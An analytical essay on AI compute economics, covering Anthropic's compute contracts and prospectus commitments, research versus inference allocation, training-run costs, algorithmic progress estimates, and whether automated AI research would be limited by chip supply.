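Compute can move between developers much faster than anyone can build a fab. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceXAI. The rental added nothing to the world's supply, but it covered compute equal to a quarter of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025 and nearly half of SpaceXAI's.

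SpaceXAI is still competing in AI and is expanding Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents. But it had more chips than its own products could profitably use, while Anthropic didn't have enough to serve all its customers. Inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of Anthropic, values the contract at up to $45 billion until May 2029 and says either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore lose the capacity in about three months if SpaceXAI's own models become popular. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October the two companies' deals had grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029.

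Chip designers can redirect supply too. Nvidia has shifted manufacturing capacity from H200 chips meant for China, where export restrictions made sales uncertain, to Vera Rubin, the system built around its newest chip. The swap isn't one for one, because Rubin needs 3 nm wafers and the H200 is made on the older 5 nm family, though packaging lines are easier to reassign. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and a Rubin as several, so the shift probably raises the world's total compute as well as moving it away from Chinese buyers.

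Taking a larger share of compute during a shortage is expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute between July and September 2026, at prices the company calls significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts. That was about half of its compute and infrastructure spending for the quarter, which the research firm Sacra puts at $9.863 billion in its company profile, *Anthropic*. If short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra to get it immediately. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, though a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations also contributed.

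### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, gave outsiders their best view yet of a leading developer's compute contracts. Within two days, journalists and analysts had drawn totals from it ranging from $269 billion to about $800 billion.

The estimates differ mostly because they count different contracts. The lowest, from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), is a minimum for contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Adding $120.5 billion for SpaceX gives almost exactly the $389.9 billion that *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports for those four suppliers. Kahn's minimum for all the major cloud contracts, including those with the smaller firms Nscale and Lambda, is $475 billion. Chip leases raise that to as much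 as $750 billion.

Forlini reached $542–567 billion by adding $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027 to $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven service agreements and equipment leases worth $630 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) gave the highest early estimate, roughly $800 billion, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Adding these estimates together would count many contracts twice.

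Anthropic then reported its own total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases in an amendment of 2 November, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The total included short-term deals, leases that had not yet begun and contracts signed after September. Eight days later it was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

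Anthropic must pay $451.6 billion, about half the total it owes, before the end of 2030, and the rest between 2031 and 2045. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026.

Anthropic's compute commitments for the next year are 3.2 times the $21.9 billion it spent in the 12 months to September 2026. It spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Its spending in the last quarter of 2025 was about $3.0 billion, based on revenue of about $2.04 billion and Tully's figure of 67 cents of revenue for each dollar of compute. If each dollar also buys 30% to 49% more compute, Anthropic has contracted for more than fourfold growth. The comparison is rough because payments can fall due before or after the chips start running, but it suggests that the fourfold rate in the headroom calculation will hold for Anthropic until late 2027 if its suppliers deliver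 on time.

Anthropic can pay for the first year. Sacra puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September. The share sale was meant to add $56–63 billion before fees, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. Tully calculates that 70% of the $630 billion is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. It depends on customers to pay for later years, and many of them can cut their usage with little or no notice.

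Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring in. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may not be able to pay. He said it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. A company that does this will be short of compute in most of the scenarios it considers likely. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that demand will be below 100 units and a 50% chance that demand will be above 200. If it orders 100 units, there is a 50% chance that it will have less than half of what it needs. Anthropic's shortage in 2026, and the premium it paid for short-term compute, may therefore be partly due to its own caution two or three years earlier as well as to a lack of chips.

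### Research and inference

Each developer must decide how many of its chips to use for developing new models and how many for serving customers. Company accounts and press reports allow rough estimates of that split for a few developers. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Developer and period | Research compute | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
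| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The 2024 figures for OpenAI come from documents the company showed investors that September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. The documents list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research cost to $2 billion. The table leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

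Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly, which puts each half at about $8 billion of its $16.3 billion cloud bill. OpenAI's accounts for that year, which the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calculates that close to half of those costs, about $17 billion, went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. That is consistent with the cloud bill, though OpenAI also rented from other companies.

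Research fell from three-quarters to half of OpenAI's compute spending, but the amount spent on it still rose by about 60%. Its share fell because spending on inference more than quadrupled. A falling share is therefore poor evidence that serving customers is crowding out research. Better evidence would be research compute growing more slowly than the developer had planned, but no developer publishes its plans.

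Epoch AI took the $4.1 billion figure for Anthropic's research from a press report and calculated the inference cost from a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $4.38 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Adding $3.0 billion for the last quarter gives about $7.4 billion, a little more than the $6.8 billion total in the table.

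Estimates of the split in 2026 are less reliable. Kahn reports that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a total for all uses smaller than the research figure alone, so the $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. If the $2.4 billion is right and covers all inference, about 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research, a larger share than in 2025. That would be surprising for a company whose revenue had grown 14-fold in a year, although the price it gets for each unit of compute has also risen a lot.

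### The cost of final training runs

In 2024, OpenAI put about $500 million, roughly 10% of its research compute spending, into the final training runs for models it released. Epoch AI puts the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax.

OpenAI doesn't publish these costs, so Epoch AI estimated them. For most models it used a formula of this kind:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × fraction of that speed achieved) × price of chip time

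Suppose training a model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o. An H100 can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 25% of that speed, the training run takes about 22 million chip-hours, which cost about $45 million at $2 an hour.

Epoch AI had better evidence about the data centre used to train GPT-4.5, the most expensive model of the period, than about the number of operations. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges, 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2, give about $370 million. GPT-4.5 therefore probably accounts for most of the $500 million.

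A final training run can take a small share of a developer's yearly spending but a large share of its chips while it lasts. GPT-4.5 probably trained between May and September 2024. OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000 over that year, so it may have had around 200,000 mid-year. Training on 65,000 of them would have tied up about a third of the fleet for four months. A final run can therefore be a serious sacrifice for a developer short of chips, even if doubling its yearly spending on such runs would take only a ninth of the money it spends on other research.

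MiniMax's higher share is due in large part to one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%, which is an underestimate because Epoch AI couldn't also remove the experiments behind those models. Companies that trail the leaders might spend more of their budget on final runs, since they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax fits that idea better than Z.ai does, but three companies are too few to test it.

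All of these are shares of spending. Experiments often leave chips idle between jobs or after a failure, while developers work hard to keep them in use during a final run. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

### How a developer would divide its chips

A developer gets the most from its chips when the last hour of chip time is worth the same in every use. If an extra hour of serving customers is worth $9 and an extra hour of experiments is worth $5, moving one hour from experiments to customers gains $4. As the developer moves more hours, the additional requests it serves become less valuable and the experiments it gives up become more promising. It should stop when an hour is worth the same in both uses. The same reasoning applies to chip time spent on security and safety work.

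For example, imagine a developer with 12,000 chips. When *x* thousand of them serve customers, the next hour of inference is worth 12 − *x* dollars. When *y* thousand do research, the next hour of research is worth 9 − *y*/2 dollars. The values meet when each use has 6,000 chips and the last hour in each is worth $6. Now suppose a popular product makes every hour of inference worth $3 more:

| Situation | Chips | For inference | For research | Value of the last hour |
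|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the product | 12,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | $6 |
| After it, with no more chips for sale | 12,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | $7 |
| After it, with chips for rent at $6 an hour | 15,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | $6 |

When chips are scarce, the developer cuts research by a third, even though its experiments are as promising as before. If it can rent more chips at $6 an hour, it serves even more customers without cutting research. Commercial success therefore reduces research in the short run when chips are scarce, though the extra revenue may pay for more chips later if any are available.

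Developers can only approximate this rule, because managers have to guess what an experiment is worth. A sale has a known price, but an experiment's value isn't clear until well after it has run, and often not even then. Several other constraints also keep managers from moving chips freely.

AI developers don't control all the compute that runs their models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI can't reassign to research. Epoch AI estimates that this compute could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from it. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips that cloud companies use to sell its Claude models and books all the revenue. Those chips made up roughly 10% of its compute in 2025.

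The type and location of the chips also matter. Software written for one kind of chip needs work before it runs well on another. Amazon's Trainium2 may have made up about half of Anthropic's chips, measured by power, at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has spent years building a system that assigns jobs across four kinds of chip. Large training runs need thousands of closely linked chips, so spare capacity scattered across many data centres may be useful only for inference and small experiments.

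Non-cancellable contracts can lead AI developers to use more chips for research. Anthropic must pay for the compute it has contracted, even if it goes unused, so if customers leave, running any experiment with some value is better than leaving the chips idle. A slump in sales could therefore give researchers more chips until the company struggled to pay for them.

A developer short of chips has good reason to tighten subscribers' usage limits before it turns away customers who pay by usage. An extra hour of use within a subscriber's allowance brings in no immediate revenue, though refusing it may lead the subscriber to cancel. In the first nine months of 2026, about 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay by usage and 21% from subscriptions. Anthropic also gives discounts for work that can wait, which moves some of it to quieter hours.

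More generally, the need for revenue encourages developers to use their compute for inference. Customers pay now, and their payments help a developer persuade lenders and suppliers to support its next data centre, while research may bring in nothing for a year or more. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more on compute than they earned in revenue, so they relied on investors for the difference. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $1.72 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, which gives it more freedom in how it divides its compute.

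Competition, however, gives developers a reason to keep compute for research, since a developer that cuts research to serve today's customers may lose them to a better model next year. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to help build its own successors. A company that believes this will protect research even if that means giving up profitable sales.

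### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

The split between research and inference is based on what compute is for, which makes it a poor guide to what the chips are doing during reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of programming, many times. A grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The chips produce the attempts by running the model just as they would for a customer, so much of the computing is inference, although accountants count the cost as research.

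As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and training on that token takes six. If the developer trains on every attempt the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But generation uses chips less efficiently, so it takes a larger share of chip time. If chips reach 5% of their theoretical speed while generating and 30% while training, generation takes two-thirds of the time. For reinforcement learning, Epoch AI gives 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another, so these estimates are uncertain.

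The overlap makes it easier to move chips between customers and research. A developer can use chips for reinforcement learning at night, when fewer customers need them, and return them to customers in the morning. That would be much harder with a training run like GPT-4.5's, which needed tens of thousands of linked chips for months.

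## How far capability growth depends on more chips

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute grew four- or fivefold in 2025, and limits on chip output will eventually slow that growth. Premise 3 is that capabilities will then grow more slowly too. Hardly anyone disputes this, but estimates of the size of the slowdown differ by more than a factor of two. Better algorithms also raise capabilities, and researchers disagree about how many chips it takes to find and use them.

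### How compute and algorithms combine

Effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, so on a logarithmic scale their growth adds up:

ln(growth in effective compute) = ln(growth in physical compute) + ln(growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Measured capabilities rise by roughly the same amount each time compute grows by a given factor. Going from 10 units of compute to 100 improves them about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A year's progress is therefore roughly proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grew that year.

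Suppose physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, so that effective compute grows 24-fold. Then chips become scarcer and physical compute only doubles each year. On a logarithmic scale its growth has halved, from two doublings a year to one. The effect on the total depends on what happens to the algorithms:

| Case | Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Speed of progress |
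|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4-fold | 6-fold | 24-fold | 100% |
| Compute slows, algorithms don't | 2-fold | 6-fold | 12-fold | 78% |
| Algorithms slow in proportion | 2-fold | 2.45-fold | 4.9-fold | 50% |

Slower growth in the chip supply would slow algorithmic progress in proportion if researchers found improvements mainly by running experiments, because the number of experiments could grow only as fast as the chip supply. If they found improvements mainly by thinking, progress would continue at its old pace.

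### How fast algorithms improve

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, inferred algorithmic efficiency, which can't be observed directly, by comparing models' test results with the compute used to train them. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they first needed a way to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They fitted a single scale of model capability and benchmark difficulty to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

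They then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training operations) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes with the same methods, so that only compute differed. They had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the average *k* was 0.168. Subtracting the effect of compute from each leading model's capability left *b*, which rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's improvement in algorithms with compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute.

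The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and algorithms account for about 0.30 of those units, a little over half. The remaining 0.25 would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, close to the 4.3-fold annual growth that Our World in Data gives for notable models since 2010.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. LLaMA 2 alone gives an estimate of about fourfold and Llama 3.1 about twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they used the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

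For the effects of a chip shortage, this uncertainty matters less than whether algorithmic progress itself needs more chips. If compute growth drops from fourfold to twofold and algorithmic progress continues at the same rate, the LLaMA 2 figures imply that overall progress slows by 26%, and the Llama 3.1 figures imply 15%.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its training runs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said some of the models had used far fewer. For comparison,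 Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, the limit of 10²⁶ covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

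Anthropic's motives are mixed. A reputation for efficient training appeals to investors, but McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which he expects would bring more of the company's models under regulation.

Kaplan's charts also show how quickly Anthropic's models have improved. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method on a different scale. Scores rose from 130 to 140.5 across three successive Claude Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025. Anthropic's unreleased models made the same gain, from 175.8 to 186.3, between August and November 2026, in about three months rather than eight. The comparison is loose because the Sonnets were not Anthropic's largest models. Still, the company's progress apparently sped up in a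 year when it was short of chips.

The three Sonnets were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, so most of the gains between them came from later stages. The pattern is clearer in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5, the most expensive model of its period to train, scores 137. o3 started from a model that was worse at predicting text, but scores 149 after extensive reinforcement learning. Models like o3 also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so some of the compute saved in training is used for inference.

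### Why a small final run may still depend on many chips

Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small compared with Anthropic's computing capacity. An H100 running at a quarter of its top 16-bit speed would need about 112 million hours to complete it. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 was equal to 1.19 million H100s and could complete it in about four days, if one run could use the whole fleet. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $225 million, less than 1% of the roughly $40 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026. Final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and the rest paid for other work, such as finding out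 what to do in those runs.

Having fewer chips for experiments can make a developer's final model much worse, even if the final training run stays the same size. Suppose a developer tests 100 ideas a year and ten of them work, each making training 20% more efficient. Together they make training 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as efficient. With half the chips for experiments, the developer tests 50 ideas. If five of them work, training becomes only about 2.5 times as efficient.

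The loss is smaller if researchers can tell in advance which ideas are promising. If the 50 ideas they rank highest include eight of the ten that work, efficiency still rises 4.3-fold, and the developer keeps 80% of its algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. How well researchers choose ideas therefore matters as much as how many experiments they can run, and the size of the final training run doesn't show either.

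Some of what analysts count as algorithmic progress comes from additional compute. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model then performs well for the compute used to train it, and analysts who count only that compute will attribute the gain to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason. Outsiders can't make the same correction for synthetic data in general, because developers rarely disclose how much of it they use.

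### Gains that grow with scale

Algorithmic progress may also depend on chips because some methods work better in larger training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times as efficient each year. The evidence that some of this progress depends on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025), which tried to find out which inventions had produced the gain.

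Gundlach and colleagues began with a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together, including the switch to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Even after allowing for inventions they had not tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

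Researchers trained networks of several sizes to compare the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

The other change that mattered more at large scale was in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues proposed a rule that put too little compute into data. A later rule, known as Chinchilla, corrected this.

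Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes 352-fold and the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, growth in compute caused much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to new ideas. Suppose a method makes training 10 times as efficient in a run of 10²² operations and 20 times as efficient in one of 10²³. A developer that moves from the smaller run to the larger will measure a doubling of algorithmic efficiency without any new invention. If the developer can't get the chips for the larger run, it gets neither the extra compute nor the doubling in efficiency.

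*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only while a developer has enough training compute to use them. Once algorithms get ahead of compute, further improvements don't raise capabilities until compute catches up.

There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to 2026. The largest network Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so they extrapolated across many orders of magnitude. The period they studied ends in 2023, before developers began training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. The earlier study judged gains that grow with scale to be negligible, though it relied on fits to published results, whereas Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments.

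The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer can't have inflated the sixfold estimate, because nearly all the models Ho and colleagues compared in 2025 were already Transformers. Newer methods might favour large runs too, but Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for this.

Anthropic's results suggest that a developer can make a lot of progress without a training run that exceeds 10²⁶ operations. But a run of nearly that size is still enormous, and the methods behind the progress might not work in a run a hundred times smaller. The leading developers can already do runs of 10²⁶ operations, so a shortage of chips probably holds them back more by limiting their experiments than by limiting the size of their final runs.

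### What slower compute growth would do to long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon of the best models on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how a slowdown in compute would change this. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve only through experiments. More experimental compute brings faster improvement, but each new idea is harder to find than the last. After some months of steady growth, this gives

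growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

where λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. For compute growing fourfold and algorithms sixfold, λ/β is about 1.3. If experimental and training compute also grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving one then halves the other.

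Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month of about 167 hours requires 4.4 doublings in task length, which takes 31 months at seven months per doubling. If compute growth halves, it takes 39 months in the milder case in the table, where algorithmic progress is unaffected, and 61 months if algorithmic progress slows in proportion.

Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach an 80% success rate on such tasks seven years later than on that trend. The 80% milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it takes place after the slowdown. Milestones that models reach before 2028 are hardly delayed.

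Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory predicts, though the gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models. Because the test covers only how the time horizon responds to training compute, it can't show whether algorithms need more chips to improve. The long delays depend on the assumption that they do, which rules out rapid progress through software alone. Whitfill and colleagues describe this assumption as contestable.

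The pace of progress has also changed in ways that are hard to explain by training compute. Ho and colleagues found that capability growth nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations on average, but METR's data show a similar change in the same year.

The second case comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops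 to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the assessment was published, so outsiders can't check the result closely.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI systems. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that allowing for this growth brings the share due to AI below half. He infers the growth from Anthropic's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a record of what the company spent on experiments. METR and Tadepalli could still both be right that training compute was not the cause. If research compute was the cause, proportional slowing is still plausible.

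### From a delivered chip to a better model

A newly delivered chip can take more than a year to improve a released model. The cloud company first has to install it, which takes from a few weeks to three months. Researchers then use it for experiments, and their findings go into the next large training run. Training and release take months more. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, probably about nine months after its training began.

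Developers can also improve an existing model much faster. Anthropic's Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 169.9 on the company's capability index, and Fable 5.1, from August, scores 174.6. The two are almost equally good at predicting text, so most of the gain probably came from further training after the first stage. Chips used this way could help produce a better model within a few months. Decisions unrelated to chip supply can also delay training. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

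Because of the lag between chip delivery and model release, models released in 2026 depend heavily on chips delivered in 2025, and much of the effect of the 2026 shortage will appear in models released in 2027. Fast progress in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the shortage did no harm.

A rough calculation puts that harm at a delay of between two weeks and three months. If the industry met 80% of demand in 2026, filling every order would have made the world's stock of AI compute about 15% larger. With Ho and colleagues' average *k*, 15% more training compute adds 0.168 × ln 1.15, or 0.023 units of capability, which the best models gain in about two weeks. If progress in algorithms also depends on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the delay is the time the stock takes to grow by 15%, which is seven or eight weeks at the 2026 rate. If the industry met only 70% of demand, the two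 delays are about four weeks and three months. The leading developers probably lost less than this, because they could outbid other users.

A lasting drop in compute growth would set AI progress back further, because the loss builds up every year. If the leading developers could no longer increase their share of the world's chips, and their compute growth fell from fourfold a year to 2.65-fold (the growth rate of the world's stock in 2026), progress would slow by 13% with algorithms still improving sixfold a year. If algorithmic improvement slowed in proportion to compute growth, progress would slow by 30%.

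## Whether AI systems doing AI research would run short of chips

Slower growth in compute slows a developer down much less if its algorithms keep improving as fast as before, and AI systems might be able to sustain that pace. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A developer with such a system could run the equivalent of a million researchers instead of employing a few thousand. But researchers test their ideas by training and running models, so a million of them might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

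Premise 4, that better algorithms and automated research can't make up for slower growth in compute, therefore depends on how far research labour can replace experiments. If it replaces them easily, AI progress could accelerate on the chips developers already have, a scenario researchers call a software intelligence explosion. If it doesn't, adding researchers soon stops speeding up progress.

### Research output from labour and compute

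Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of each input. The version most used in this debate is

research output = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% cheaper relative to compute, a developer minimising its costs will use 2% more researchers per chip. If σ is 0.5, it will use only 0.5% more, because extra researchers are a poor replacement for experiments.

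Suppose the two weights are equal, compute stays at 1, and AI raises research labour from 1 to 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and

output = 1 ÷ (0.5/1 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

Unlimited labour would remove the second fraction but leave the first, so output can never exceed 2. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5 and

output = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √100)² = 30.25

In this case output keeps rising as long as labour does. The elasticity at which the ceiling disappears is 1:

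| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

If labour grows a hundredfold, output with an elasticity of 0.83 is more than half of what it would be with an elasticity of 1. The ceiling of 32 becomes a serious obstacle only after labour has grown many thousandfold.

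The ceiling also depends on compute's weight, α, and equals 1/α when the elasticity is 0.5. Unlimited labour multiplies output by five if α is 0.2, because the developer has plenty of chips and too few good researchers, but adds only 25% if α is 0.8. A developer that is already short of chips is closer to the second case, so it has less to gain from automated researchers.

### Estimates from AI companies' spending

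Outsiders can't observe a company's research output, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, inferred the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from what companies bought. Wages at AI companies have risen while the price of a given amount of compute has fallen. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee.

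Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took wages from financial statements where possible and otherwise from job postings and salary websites, and used GPU rental rates as the price of compute. Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which means that compute per employee rose about sixfold each time wages doubled relative to the price of compute. On this estimate, AI systems doing research could make up for a shortage of chips quite well.

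But research may depend less on the total amount of compute than on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu's second version replaces K with

near-frontier experiments = *x* × (compute for experiments ÷ compute for training)

Here *x* accounts for learning from smaller experiments. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the full run is just as informative, *x* is 1,000. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. In theory the elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

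The two versions give opposite answers because the baseline uses the price of a unit of compute, while the second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. A unit of compute is then ten times cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment is ten times more expensive. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the baseline version, they were buying more of an input as it got cheaper, as they would if it easily replaced labour. In the second version, they were spending more on an input as it got more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

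Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the compute used in experiments, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. A third is probably too low, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. This wouldn't affect the estimated elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would if the ratio changed over the years. The assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes.

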